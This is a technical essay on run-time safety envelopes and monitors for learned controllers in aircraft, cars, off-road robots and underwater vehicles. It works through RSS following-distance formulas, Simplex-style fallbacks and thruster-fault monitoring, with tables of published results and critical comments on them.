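The X-62 VISTA is the most prominent aircraft to have flown under a learned controller. In 2023, agents trained by reinforcement learning flew it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board as the final backup. The 2024 barrier-function flights tested an automatic safety envelope on the same aircraft, but humans gave the commands.

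In January, Di Felice (2026) reported in *Upgraded X-62 VISTA (uncrewed F-16) ready for complex evaluation* that the Air Force was preparing to test autonomy on the upgraded aircraft in more demanding scenarios. ExecutiveGov describes the X-62 as a development platform rather than an operational aircraft, and says the upgrade adds advanced sensors and mission systems. More sensors could give a monitor information that the learned pilot does not use. They would also give the envelope more to guard against, because an aircraft that reacts to other aircraft can cause a collision in more ways than one flying alone within a fixed floor and geofence.

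Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of run-time assurance for smaller, uncrewed aircraft in cities, where conditions are less predictable. The safety software ran independently of an unassured autopilot, assessed risk in real time, and could start a contingency manoeuvre itself or leave it to a pilot. Real-time assessment is useful over a city because the safest place to land changes along the route and with the time of day. For example, a car park that is empty at night may be a bad choice at noon. But an estimate of how many people are below is much less certain than a measured distance to a runway's edge, so the envelope becomes a limit on estimated risk instead of a firm boundary.

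An aircraft without a pilot on board does not necessarily have a learned controller. Reliable Robotics, a US company that develops systems for remotely piloted aircraft, recently completed flights to collect data for the FAA on detecting and avoiding other traffic. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights*, the company's system builds on the FAA's collision avoidance system, ACAS X, and is designed to keep remotely piloted aircraft clear of all airborne traffic.

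ACAS X takes its advice from tables that engineers computed in advance by optimizing over a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move. The tables are not trained on data, and engineers can examine the advice for any encounter. The advice can still be wrong if the model is wrong, for example if real pilots turn more sharply than it assumes. Engineers can check the model with flights in busy airspace, including airport traffic patterns. The FAA is using data from these flights to finish its certification standards for such systems, so they are closer to approval than any comparable system for a learned controller.

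## Cars and off-road ground vehicles

The limits on a car depend largely on other road users, who may brake or change lanes at any moment, whereas a runway's edge is fixed. Planning for the worst they could do, as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does with a pursuing aircraft, leaves a car almost no safe states. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. If one of them steered into it, the car in the middle could not escape, and it could rule out such situations only by staying off the road.

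Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about other road users. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers and derives rules from them. A car that follows the rules should never cause a collision, though somebody else may still crash into it.

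Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that engineers could prove correct because test driving would take too long. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving. Showing that an automated car's rate was a thousand times lower would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after changing a line of the planning software. They also argued that simulation does not solve the problem, because even a simulator that correctly predicts one driving policy's accident rate may fail to model how a new policy confuses human drivers.

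### How far behind is far enough

The simplest RSS rule covers two cars travelling in the same direction in a single lane. The rear car has speed *v*₁ and the front car *v*₂. In the worst case that the rule allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at *b*₂, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react and may be accelerating at up to *a* until then. It therefore travels

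*v*₁*ρ* + *aρ*²/2

before it starts to brake, and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *aρ*. It then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's gives the smallest safe gap:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂).

If the result is negative, the formula sets *d* to zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. Then

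*d* = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m.

Most of this gap comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also guarantee 8 m/s², it would need only 14.3 m.

The derivation compares only the two cars' stopping positions. This is enough when the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, as the proof assumes, because the gap then keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The comparison can fail when a car with good brakes follows a heavy lorry. With *b*₁ = 8 and *b*₂ = 4, the formula gives a distance of zero, but the rear car needs a gap of about 2.4 m because it gains on the lorry before its own brakes take effect.

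*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, describes an RSS rule as a safety condition paired with a "proper response". While the gap is at least *d*, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Once the gap is shorter than *d*, the car has the response time *ρ* to react and must then brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is at least *d* again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is still shorter than *d*.

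This is a safety envelope in the sense used for the Simplex architecture. The safety margin *h* is the gap minus *d*, the proper response is the backup manoeuvre, and the formula already allows for delay. The proof is again by induction. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and a car that responds properly from that moment stops in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study that formally verifies and tests RSS, treats the rule as a control envelope within which a neural network may drive as freely as any other controller.

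When several cars are nearby, the monitor applies the rule to each one separately and enforces the strictest limit on acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits never contradict each other. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

When two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS requires both to brake, but the car travelling in the correct direction may brake more gently. If both are moving at 10 m/s and brake at 3 and 4 m/s² (assumed figures), they need 49 m between them, with the same response time and acceleration as before. RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways.

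### When an assumption fails

The guarantee is only as reliable as the values used for the response time, the acceleration limit, the two braking limits and the measured state. The table shows what happens to the rear car in the example if it stays exactly 43.2 m behind the front car and one of these values is wrong.

| What happens | Gap needed | Speed of the rear car at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 43.2 m | No impact |
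| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 23 km/h |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 62.4 m | 39 km/h |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 62.6 m | 45 km/h |
| The front car stops dead, for example by hitting a wall | 68.2 m | 51 km/h |

The rear car can measure its own response time and test its own brakes, but it cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. It also has to measure the front car's speed, and if it overestimates that speed by 1 m/s, the gap it leaves is about 2.6 m too short.

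*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where the network can add to the response time. In the paper's example, an extra 0.1 s lengthens the required gap by 3.8 m. The car travels about 2 m in that time, and the rest of the increase allows for the longer braking distance it needs because it may be accelerating during the delay.

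### Caution against traffic flow

An engineer could make the rule safer by assuming that the front car brakes harder, but cars would then have to keep longer gaps, and fewer could pass per hour. The figures below show how many cars can pass in an hour if each is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the required distance at 20 m/s.

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
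|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 m | 1,830 |
| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,510 |
| No limit | 68.2 m | 990 |

With no limit on how hard the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake, the car must treat that vehicle as if it were already standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want "agile" driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks the road. They give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust, which would be careful but useless in most societies. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists as a sixth rule of RSS that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

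In dense traffic, other cars also move into a long gap. Suppose one merges 20 m ahead at the same speed, and the car behind it applies the single-lane braking rule. That car has to brake at 4 m/s² for about a second, slowing from 72 to 58 km/h, and the next driver back may not expect this. Extra caution towards the car in front can therefore increase the risk of being hit from behind.

No proof can settle how cautious the car should be, because the proof works for any values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* likewise says that they depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle. This seems right to me as far as it goes

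, but two regulators could then approve different distances for the same car and proof. IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard, covers the assumptions such models make about other road users.

### Simplex-Drive

RSS specifies when a monitor should intervene, but it does not provide a controller to drive the car. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) present Simplex-Drive, an early Simplex design for automated driving. Its primary controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A verified module monitors the car's situation and, when safety requires it, switches to a backup controller based on velocity obstacles.

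A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vehicle kept its present velocity. For example, if a car is 20 m behind another that is moving at 15 m/s, any speed above 19 m/s would cause a collision within five seconds, so the backup controller has to choose a lower speed. When several vehicles are nearby, it chooses a velocity outside all of their velocity obstacles. This method suits lane changes, where the car has to consider vehicles in two lanes at once.

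Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that it always kept the car safe without reducing performance, even when the learned controller strayed from safe states. However, a basic velocity obstacle leaves much less room for other vehicles to change speed than RSS does. At 19 m/s behind a car doing 15 m/s, the RSS formula with the earlier figures requires a gap of 48 m rather than 20 m, because the front car might brake. A proof for a velocity-obstacle backup therefore needs its own assumption about how suddenly other vehicles can change speed.

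### Safe driving on a failed mission

Tsai and Hariri's mission-level framework of June 2026 caught faulty commands that driving-safety monitors missed. One of its baselines was an adapted version of Simplex-Drive. The tests used a simulated car on a highway with varying traffic and three checkpoint layouts, and included injected faults that persisted and others that partly cleared up.

Another baseline, ORCA, is a collision-avoidance method related to velocity obstacles. The results for 108 runs per monitor were:

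| Monitor | Missions completed | Restricted-area violations | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving rules, predicted states | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Adapted Simplex-Drive | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving and mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

Cars with the two monitors that intervened most completed no more missions than the car with no monitor. The differences among the first five rows could be due to chance, since each completion rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points.

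Tsai and Hariri also tried the framework with a driving network trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated highway, which they did not retrain for the missions. On its own, the network completed 28% of 36 runs. It completed 25% with a driving-safety monitor and 75% with the full framework. The test was small, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Predicting further ahead improved the monitor, with little further gain beyond four steps. A monitor that predicted one step ahead intervened about 17 times per run and completed 52% of missions, while one that predicted four steps ahead intervened five times and completed 72%. Predicting eight steps ahead raised completion only to 73%. With no injected faults, the four-step monitor still rejected 8% of the commands it should have accepted. The 8% figure is rough, because the completion rates in this part of the study are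 all multiples of a sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting.

The weak part of the system was its fallback, which kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. The fallback had already taken over in all 30 of the failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle. Tsai and Hariri do not report collisions separately, so it is unclear how many of these cases ended in a crash. Slowing down in dense traffic does not get the car back to a missed checkpoint, and a better monitor would not change that. The car would need a fallback that can plan a new route.

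### Two drivers in one production car

NVIDIA supplies carmakers with software that runs a learned driving stack and a classical one in parallel, and the Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use it. In its announcement, NVIDIA says the learned stack is an end-to-end AI system for "core driving" and the classical safety stack adds redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, the classical stack has safety-certified perception and planning, and the learned stack runs Alpamayo, the family of models whose explanations Yu and colleagues checked.

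The company has given three accounts of how the car chooses between the two. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in January that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). Sarah Tariq, who runs its driving software, said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's (RoboHorizon, *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed*, 2026). A diagram in a brief on Halos, the company's safety system, shows the controls receiving either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. It labels the inputs to this choice as safety guardrails, anomalies and uncertainty (NVIDIA, 2025).

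All three could describe parts of one mechanism, but those parts would fail in different ways. A switch that depends on the model's confidence misses confident mistakes, such as TaxiNet's errors caused by the aircraft's shadow. Comparing two paths identifies the better one, but that path may still be unsafe. Validation is closest to a Simplex decision module, provided the check does not rely on the learned model's perception of the road.

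These descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the design:

- the checks that a learned plan has to pass, and how far ahead they look
- the level of confidence at which the car falls back
- whether the car confirms that the classical stack could still recover after the next learned command
- when control returns to the learned driver, and how often the car switches.

Cruise's five-level fallback scale gave more detail on how a car responds to malfunctions, but it did not describe an independent check on each planned path, so it does not fill the same gaps.

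It is also unclear how much the two stacks share. RoboHorizon reports that the whole system in the CLA runs on one chip and uses no lidar. If both stacks use the same sensors, glare could hide a pedestrian from both. NVIDIA's brief reports more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", but the count doesn't show whether any of them would catch such a case.

Huang called the CLA's system the only one he knew of in which every line of code, the chip and the system were safety certified. The certificates listed in NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* are narrower, covering the operating system, the development processes and parts of the hardware. An outside body has also assessed the driving software against UN requirements for complex electronics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software, from nominal safety, which concerns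 whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. A car with excellent functional safety can still crash because of a bad decision.

For now, the CLA's system is level 2 on the usual scale of driving automation, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a car designed for future robotaxi services that also runs both stacks in parallel. The choice between the stacks matters far more in a robotaxi because there is no driver as backup. In *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Potter reported that none of the European robotaxi, van and lorry projects on NVIDIA's platform was running as a full commercial service in October, and that most still needed regulatory approval.

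### What the standards ask of a fallback

How a car is expected to respond to a failure depends on its level of automation. According to NVIDIA's summary of how it applies ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, a level 2 system must detect the failure and return control to the driver, while at levels 3 and 4 the car must keep operating safely and reach a minimal risk condition.

Returning control to the driver takes time, so the envelope also has to keep the car safe during the handover. If the driver needs five seconds (an assumed figure) to look up and take over, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time. In NVIDIA's example, sudden heavy rain impairs the sensors, and the system is designed to hand over to the driver, or to come to a safe stop if it detects significant danger.

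A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, as in the Cruise collision. Developers have to show, for example, that the car very rarely fails to detect a pedestrian. A monitor that checks only for broken components would satisfy the purpose of the first standard but miss the hazards covered by the second.

Monitoring also continues across the fleet. Potter reports that NVIDIA's European partners use Halos Safe to combine test results and fleet data into evidence that regulators can trace. Like Denney and Pai's indicators, such records could show whether the backup takes over more often after an update.

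### Driving without lanes

An off-road vehicle meets fewer other drivers, but it has no lanes, which RSS uses to define positions, and no road surface to make braking predictable. On level, loose ground with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.4, a vehicle can brake at about 3.9 m/s². On a 15° downhill slope, gravity reduces this to 1.25 m/s², so the distance needed to stop from 10 m/s grows from 13 m to 40 m. On slopes steeper than about 22°, the vehicle slides even with its wheels locked, so it cannot use stopping as a fallback.

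The monitor therefore has to check the ground along the whole path of the backup manoeuvre before the vehicle starts down the slope. It also has to estimate friction, which it can measure only where the vehicle has already driven. Assuming the slipperiest ground the area might contain is cautious, but the vehicle then drives slowly even on firm ground.

Obstacles are also harder to define off-road. A detector that reports anything solid-looking, like the lidar algorithm in *Perception Simplex*, may stop the vehicle for tall grass it could drive through. It may also miss a ditch, which can return few or no lidar points. A learned component could help tell grass from rock, but the monitor would then depend on the kind of perception it is supposed to check.

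Monitoring is much easier when the vehicle has a planned path. Jäger and colleagues finished their 2025 study by running their switching controller on a real Clearpath Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot. The envelope extended a fixed distance from the path, so the monitor did not have to assess the terrain because whoever chose the path had already done so.

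## Underwater vehicles

An envelope at a fixed distance from a path, like the Husky's, works only if the vehicle can accurately estimate its distance from the path. A submerged vehicle's estimate becomes less accurate as a mission goes on, because satellite signals do not reach it and most substitute sensors measure motion rather than position.

### How drift uses up a geofence

Most autonomous underwater vehicles combine an inertial system with a Doppler velocity log, according to *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026). The inertial system's errors accumulate, like those of the inertial monitor on the taxiing aircraft. The velocity log sends beams of sound to the seabed and calculates the vehicle's velocity from the change in the echoes' pitch. These measurements limit the inertial errors, but a steady velocity error still causes a growing position error.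 But a pressure sensor measures depth directly and hardly drifts, so a depth limit can keep the same margin throughout a mission.

If a velocity log has a typical error of 0.02 m/s that changes at random every second, the errors largely cancel, and the estimated position is off by about 1.2 m after an hour. A steady error of the same size puts it off by 72 m. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) reports the same effect on a smaller scale. Over three simulated hours, the estimated position of a stationary vehicle drifted by 0.56 m per hour with a slowly changing sensor bias and by 0.21 m per hour with random noise alone. A simulator that models only random noise therefore underestimates navigation error.

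Steady errors arise, for example, when the log is slightly misaligned with the vehicle. *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* (2026) notes that operators traditionally correct for these errors by sailing on the surface and comparing the log with satellite measurements.

*Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) reports an average drift of about 100 m per hour, or 5–10% of the distance travelled. A steady velocity error of less than 3 cm/s would cause this much drift. The drift was about the same when a neural network replaced the velocity log, but a monitor using that network would, like the controller, depend on a learned component.

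To keep such a vehicle inside a geofence, the monitor has to widen its margin as time passes. Let *D* be the estimated distance to the fence, *s* the distance needed to stop, *r* the drift rate and *t* the time since the last reliable position fix. The safety margin is

*h* = *D* − *s* − *rt*.

Suppose the vehicle works 200 m from the fence. With the speed, deceleration and current from the earlier example, and the current flowing towards the fence, *s* is about 19 m. Assume that the vehicle can then hold its position. With a drift of 100 m per hour, the margin shrinks as follows:

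| Time since last fix | Allowance for drift | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 181 m |
| 30 min | 50 m | 131 m |
| 1 h | 100 m | 81 m |
| 1 h 49 min | 181 m | 0 m |

After that, the monitor can no longer confirm that the vehicle will stay inside the fence, even if the vehicle has not moved closer to it.

This calculation is probably optimistic. The two measured drift rates agree only at speeds of 1 to 2 km per hour, and this vehicle travels at 5.4 km per hour. If drift depends on distance, it amounts to 270–540 m per hour and uses up the margin in 20 to 40 minutes. The measured missions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the largest error in individual trials ranged from 2% to 10% of the distance travelled. An envelope has to allow for the worst plausible drift rate rather than the average.

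A satellite fix at the surface resets the drift allowance to zero, but the vehicle has to start its ascent in time. The ascent from 30 m in the earlier example carried the vehicle 50 m sideways. If that drift is towards the fence, the vehicle has to start half an hour before the margin in the table runs out. Acoustic beacons installed along the route beforehand can correct the position without an ascent. *Optimal Anchor Deployment and Topology Design for Large-Scale AUV Navigation* (2025) describes vehicles that pass through clusters of such beacons and accumulate position error between clusters.

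### Slow links and a changing vehicle

A remote operator can do little to help an underwater vehicle. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes acoustic links as typically carrying kilobits per second, with long, variable delays and interruptions. At an assumed 5 kilobits per second, a 100-kilobyte sonar image takes 160 seconds to send, during which a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s travels 240 m. Even Cruise's remote staff, who connected to the car in San Francisco within five seconds, were too late to help.

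Cameras can help at short range in clear water, but murky water reduces their range, according to *Vision-based Underwater Formation Control With Input Saturations via Barrier Lyapunov Functions* (De Carli, Zenário and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes the forces of the water on a vehicle as complex and often hard to predict. These forces change with the vehicle's load. *CORL-AUV* (2026) notes that a single mission may require several sensor configurations, each of which changes how the vehicle moves through the water.

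An envelope computed for one configuration may be wrong for the next. If a new sensor reduces the vehicle's deceleration from 0.1 to 0.08 m/s², the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s grows from 11.25 m to about 14 m. Engineers can recompute the envelope for each configuration or use the most restrictive one throughout.

### What slow motion buys

An underwater vehicle at 1 m/s covers half a metre in half a second, while a car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m, so the underwater vehicle has time for calculations that would come too late on the road. Chen and colleagues used this time to have a large language model plan a new route after a steering failure.

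The vehicle is 1.83 m long and checks its position ten times a second. If it is more than 3 m off its path for five checks in a row, the language model proposes a new route, speed and turning radius. A conventional program then checks that the route stays far enough inside the lake's boundary, that the speed is within limits and that the damaged vehicle can make the turns. If the plan fails any of these checks, the model receives a list of the failures and tries again. After a set number of failed plans, the vehicle holds its heading and slows to its minimum speed.

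For the fault test, the team removed the lower rudder before launch. They gave the vehicle a plan with turns of 4 m radius, although they estimated that it now needed about 10 m. It ran wide at the first turn. The model generated a new plan with a radius of 12 m and a speed of 1 knot (0.5 m/s) instead of 2, which reduced the sideways acceleration needed to turn to one-twelfth. This plan passed all three checks at the first attempt, and the vehicle completed its mission. In a run with an intact rudder, the vehicle strayed up to 2.8 m from the path without raising an alarm.

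The lake test avoided most of the difficulties of working under water. The vehicle stayed within 0.3 m of the surface of a calm lake, used satellite positioning, and had a mobile-phone link to a computer on shore, where the language model ran. Chen and colleagues tested currents and a faulty velocity log only in simulation. The checker had no bad plan to reject in the lake, so the test shows only that it can accept a good one. The last-resort manoeuvre is also weak, because a vehicle that holds its heading in a lake eventually reaches the shore.

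At 1 knot, the replanned vehicle would make almost no headway against a current of 0.5 m/s, and none of the three checks includes a term for current. A slower vehicle also takes longer to cover the same distance, so its position has more time to drift. At a drift rate of 100 m per hour, the drift over a 1 km leg is about 19 m at 1.5 m/s and 56 m at 0.5 m/s. The manager of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme also said that underwater missions can take longer, and that problems with navigation, sensing and communication make them even harder.

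### Finding a failing thruster

The most fully documented underwater system from that programme deals with faults in a vehicle's thrusters. A weak thruster can pull the vehicle off course and invalidate the model behind its envelope. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, built at Vanderbilt for a simulated BlueROV2, a small robot that people normally steer through a cable. The robot has four thrusters for horizontal motion and two for vertical.

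A neural network checks for thruster faults once a second. Its 13 inputs are the six thruster commands, the six thruster rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading. Its output is one of 22 classes. One class means that all thrusters work at 90% efficiency or better, and another means that a vertical thruster has failed. Each of the other 20 identifies one of the four horizontal thrusters and its efficiency, which is either below 50% or in one of four ten-point ranges between 50% and 90%.

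An assurance monitor then tests whether the inputs fit the verdict. A second network maps the inputs to a point in a space where examples of the same fault lie close together. For each possible verdict, the monitor calculates

*a* = distance to the centre of that verdict's examples / distance to the nearest other centre.

A small *a* means a good fit. The monitor converts each *a* into a conformal p-value. The *credibility* of the network's verdict is its own p-value, and the *confidence* is 1 minus the largest p-value of any other verdict. An evaluator combines the two and accepts the verdict if

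0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1.

Counting confidence against a verdict helps when the inputs resemble none of the known conditions. Every p-value is then close to zero, so credibility is near 0 and confidence is near 1. The score is about −0.3, and the evaluator rejects the verdict. Stojcsics and colleagues found the weights by searching for those that gave the fewest errors among accepted verdicts on eight simulated test sequences.

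If the evaluator accepts a fault, the response depends on its severity:

- **Mild fault in a horizontal thruster (50–90% efficiency).** The system weakens the partner thruster to match, so that the vehicle does not turn. For a thruster at 63%, it sets the partner to 65%, the middle of the step.
- **Severe fault in a horizontal thruster (below 50%).** It switches off both thrusters of the pair, which halves the horizontal thrust.
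- **Fault in a vertical thruster.** It raises a warning and leaves the thrust unchanged, because weakening the other vertical thruster could leave the vehicle unable to surface. If the warning persists, the vehicle surfaces.

If the evaluator rejects the verdict, the system continues normal operation. This avoids needless changes to the thrust, but if a real fault is unfamiliar to the monitor, the system does not respond to it until the evaluator accepts a later verdict.

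### More than 400 simulated runs

The researchers used 349 five-minute simulated runs to train and calibrate the system. They then tested it in 60 shorter missions, three for each of the 20 horizontal faults, with sharper turns than in training. They compared the monitor with a simpler rule that accepted a verdict only if the network's output score was at least 0.99.

| Method | Verdicts rejected | Correct verdicts accepted | Accuracy |
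|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0% | 100% | 84.05% |
| Network's own score | 81.24% | 21.45% | 33.24% |
| Assurance monitor and evaluator | 12.54% | 98.37% | 93.85% |

For the two methods that reject verdicts, accuracy counts correct verdicts accepted and wrong verdicts rejected. The published table also lists 84.05% for the network alone in the third column, because it uses the same figure for recall and accuracy there. The figures imply that the monitor rejected about 70% of the network's wrong verdicts and fewer than 2% of its correct ones. The network's own score was almost useless for deciding which verdicts to reject, since the 0.99 threshold rejected nearly four in five correct ones.

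Even with the monitor, about 5% of all verdicts were wrong but accepted, or roughly three a minute at one verdict per second. The published results do not separate errors that do little harm, such as confusing 63% efficiency with 58%, from those that could turn the vehicle off course, such as blaming the wrong thruster. Vanderbilt University reports that a later version of the monitor eliminates most false reports of failure, but gives no figures.

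The network's accuracy was 92.6% on validation data and 84% in the test missions. Stojcsics and colleagues attribute the drop to the sharper turns. It may also have come partly from how they split the data. They shuffled individual seconds of data before splitting them, so the training and validation sets contained neighbouring moments from the same runs. Splitting by whole runs would have given a fairer estimate of performance on a new mission.

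Reallocating the thrust greatly improved the missions:

| | No fault | Fault, no reallocation | Fault, with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions not finished | – | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Average distance from the path | 1.69 m | 5.75 m | 1.99 m |
| Average time of finished missions | 88.67 s | 90.55 s | 88.21 s |

Stojcsics and colleagues report an average path error of 1.63 m with reallocation, but this excludes the two kinds of fault in which the vehicle never finished. The 1.99 m figure covers all twenty kinds of fault, as does the 5.75 m figure it should be compared with. The mission times are not very informative because they exclude the missions that failed.

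The system took 2.4 seconds on average to respond. All six unfinished missions involved a rear thruster at 41% efficiency. The system identified those faults within about two seconds, but the vehicle could not finish with the rear pair switched off. A more accurate monitor would not have changed that.

Switching off a pair of thrusters also changes the rest of the envelope. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so half the thrust gives about 71% of the top speed. If a vehicle's top speed falls from 1.5 m/s to 1.06 m/s, its progress home against a 0.5 m/s current falls from 1 m/s to 0.56 m/s, and the trip takes almost 1.8 times as long. The software's failsafe sends the vehicle home while the battery still suffices, and its threshold would have to allow for the slower trip.

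The vehicle's sensing depends on learned components too. A low-cost echo sounder measures a single distance, which the software adds to a map of obstacles, and a neural network filters noise out of the readings. Another network finds the pipeline in the side-scan sonar image. When the monitor for that network flags images as unfamiliar, the vehicle first slows to its minimum speed, and if the images become even less familiar, it stops updating the pipeline's position. Parts of a pipeline may be buried, so the software waits two minutes before it treats the pipeline as lost. This avoids false alarms, but a vehicle that has lost the pipeline can stray from it for two minutes.

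All these results come from simulation. In 2021 Stojcsics and colleagues described the move to a real BlueROV2 as future work. Vanderbilt later described the software as "prepared to operate on the real ROV hardware", but the demonstrations in that description are simulated.

### A proof for four starting points

Before these fault tests, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues at Vanderbilt tried to prove in *Case Study* (2020) that a learned controller would steer an underwater vehicle round an obstacle. The controller is a small network that receives the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle will pass if it keeps going straight. It outputs a change of heading and a speed. The vehicle had to stay more than 2 m from the centre of a box with 1 m edges.

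The full simulator was too complex to analyse, so the team replaced the sonar with a small neural network and the vehicle's dynamics with a linear model in two dimensions. At each one-second step, they computed a set containing every position that this simplified vehicle could reach. In three of four scenarios, the set never came within 2 m of the obstacle's centre. In the fourth, the vehicle started 17 m away and headed for the obstacle, and the set overlapped the forbidden area after 11 seconds. This result is inconclusive because the set deliberately includes positions that the simplified vehicle could not reach.

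The proof effectively covers only four starting points, because each scenario allowed the initial values of the state variables to vary by only 0.0001. The simplified model also differed from the simulator by about 0.6 m on average. The vehicle is 2 m long, and if its position refers to its centre, 2 m between centres can leave as little as 0.3 m between the hull and a corner of the box. With an error of 0.6 m, the vehicle could therefore hit the box in a scenario verified as safe.

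A runtime monitor could help in the inconclusive case. With the deceleration assumed earlier, the vehicle needs 11.25 m to stop in still water and has almost 15 m before it enters the forbidden area. A monitor could give the network time to turn the vehicle away and, if it doesn't, stop the vehicle while there is still room.

### The seafloor inspection

In January 2020, DARPA described a demonstration by Vanderbilt, the University of Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman. An autonomous vehicle had to inspect seafloor infrastructure, following a set path without a map or earlier experience of the area. Learned components supported its perception and control, and the researchers integrated tools for assuring those components. According to DARPA, the vehicle needed only basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and it did in one mission work that would usually take several, using much less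 time and energy.

DARPA gave no figures and did not specify whether the test took place at sea, in a tank or in a simulator. For the other two domains, the same announcement describes physical tests on a small aircraft and an off-road military vehicle. The reported gains are in inspection efficiency and do not show how often a monitor intervened or whether it prevented a collision. Northrop Grumman also helped develop the simulator that Ruchkin and colleagues used for their pipeline confidence study.

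### Barriers in simulation, learned controllers in the water

Most recent work on underwater envelopes has been limited to simulation. The filter of Han and colleagues can keep a moving object in view as well as avoid collisions. In one simulation, the primary controller was meant to hold the vehicle near its starting point while an object moved across the vehicle's 40° field of view. The filter backed the vehicle away so that at least 90% of the object's possible positions stayed in view. Losing sight of an object worsens every later estimate of its position, so keeping it in view also helps the filter avoid collisions.

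De Carli and colleagues apply a similar rule to a group of BlueROV2 Heavy robots that follow one another by camera, without exchanging messages. Each follower must stay close enough to see the robot ahead without hitting it. The controller aims for limits somewhat stricter than the physical ones, and relaxes them when the thrusters are too weak to keep the robot within them. If the physical minimum distance were 1 m and the stricter limit 1.5 m, for example, the controller could move the enforced limit anywhere between the two. The robot keeps to the physical limit only when its thrusters have enough force, so a strong current could still cause a collision. De Carli and colleagues tested the design in a detailed simulator.

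*Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) instead uses a barrier function during training, rewarding a simulated vehicle for staying more than 1 m from obstacles. This can produce a safer controller, but the reward does not block unsafe commands once the vehicle is in service.

In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), a simple fallback controller steers a simulated vehicle to an opening at the surface. The fallback reliably gets there but takes a direct path through a contaminated area, which a better controller would avoid. Entering the area only reduces the vehicle's reward in this task. If it also broke a safety rule, the fallback would be unsafe even though it reaches the opening.

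Tests in water have focused on how well learned controllers perform. In *FATHOM* (2026), one vehicle followed another in an indoor tank, with 24 trials per controller. The follower used only its own camera and motion sensors, and the tank's motion-capture system measured the result. A tank allows such accurate measurement but excludes currents and long-term drift.

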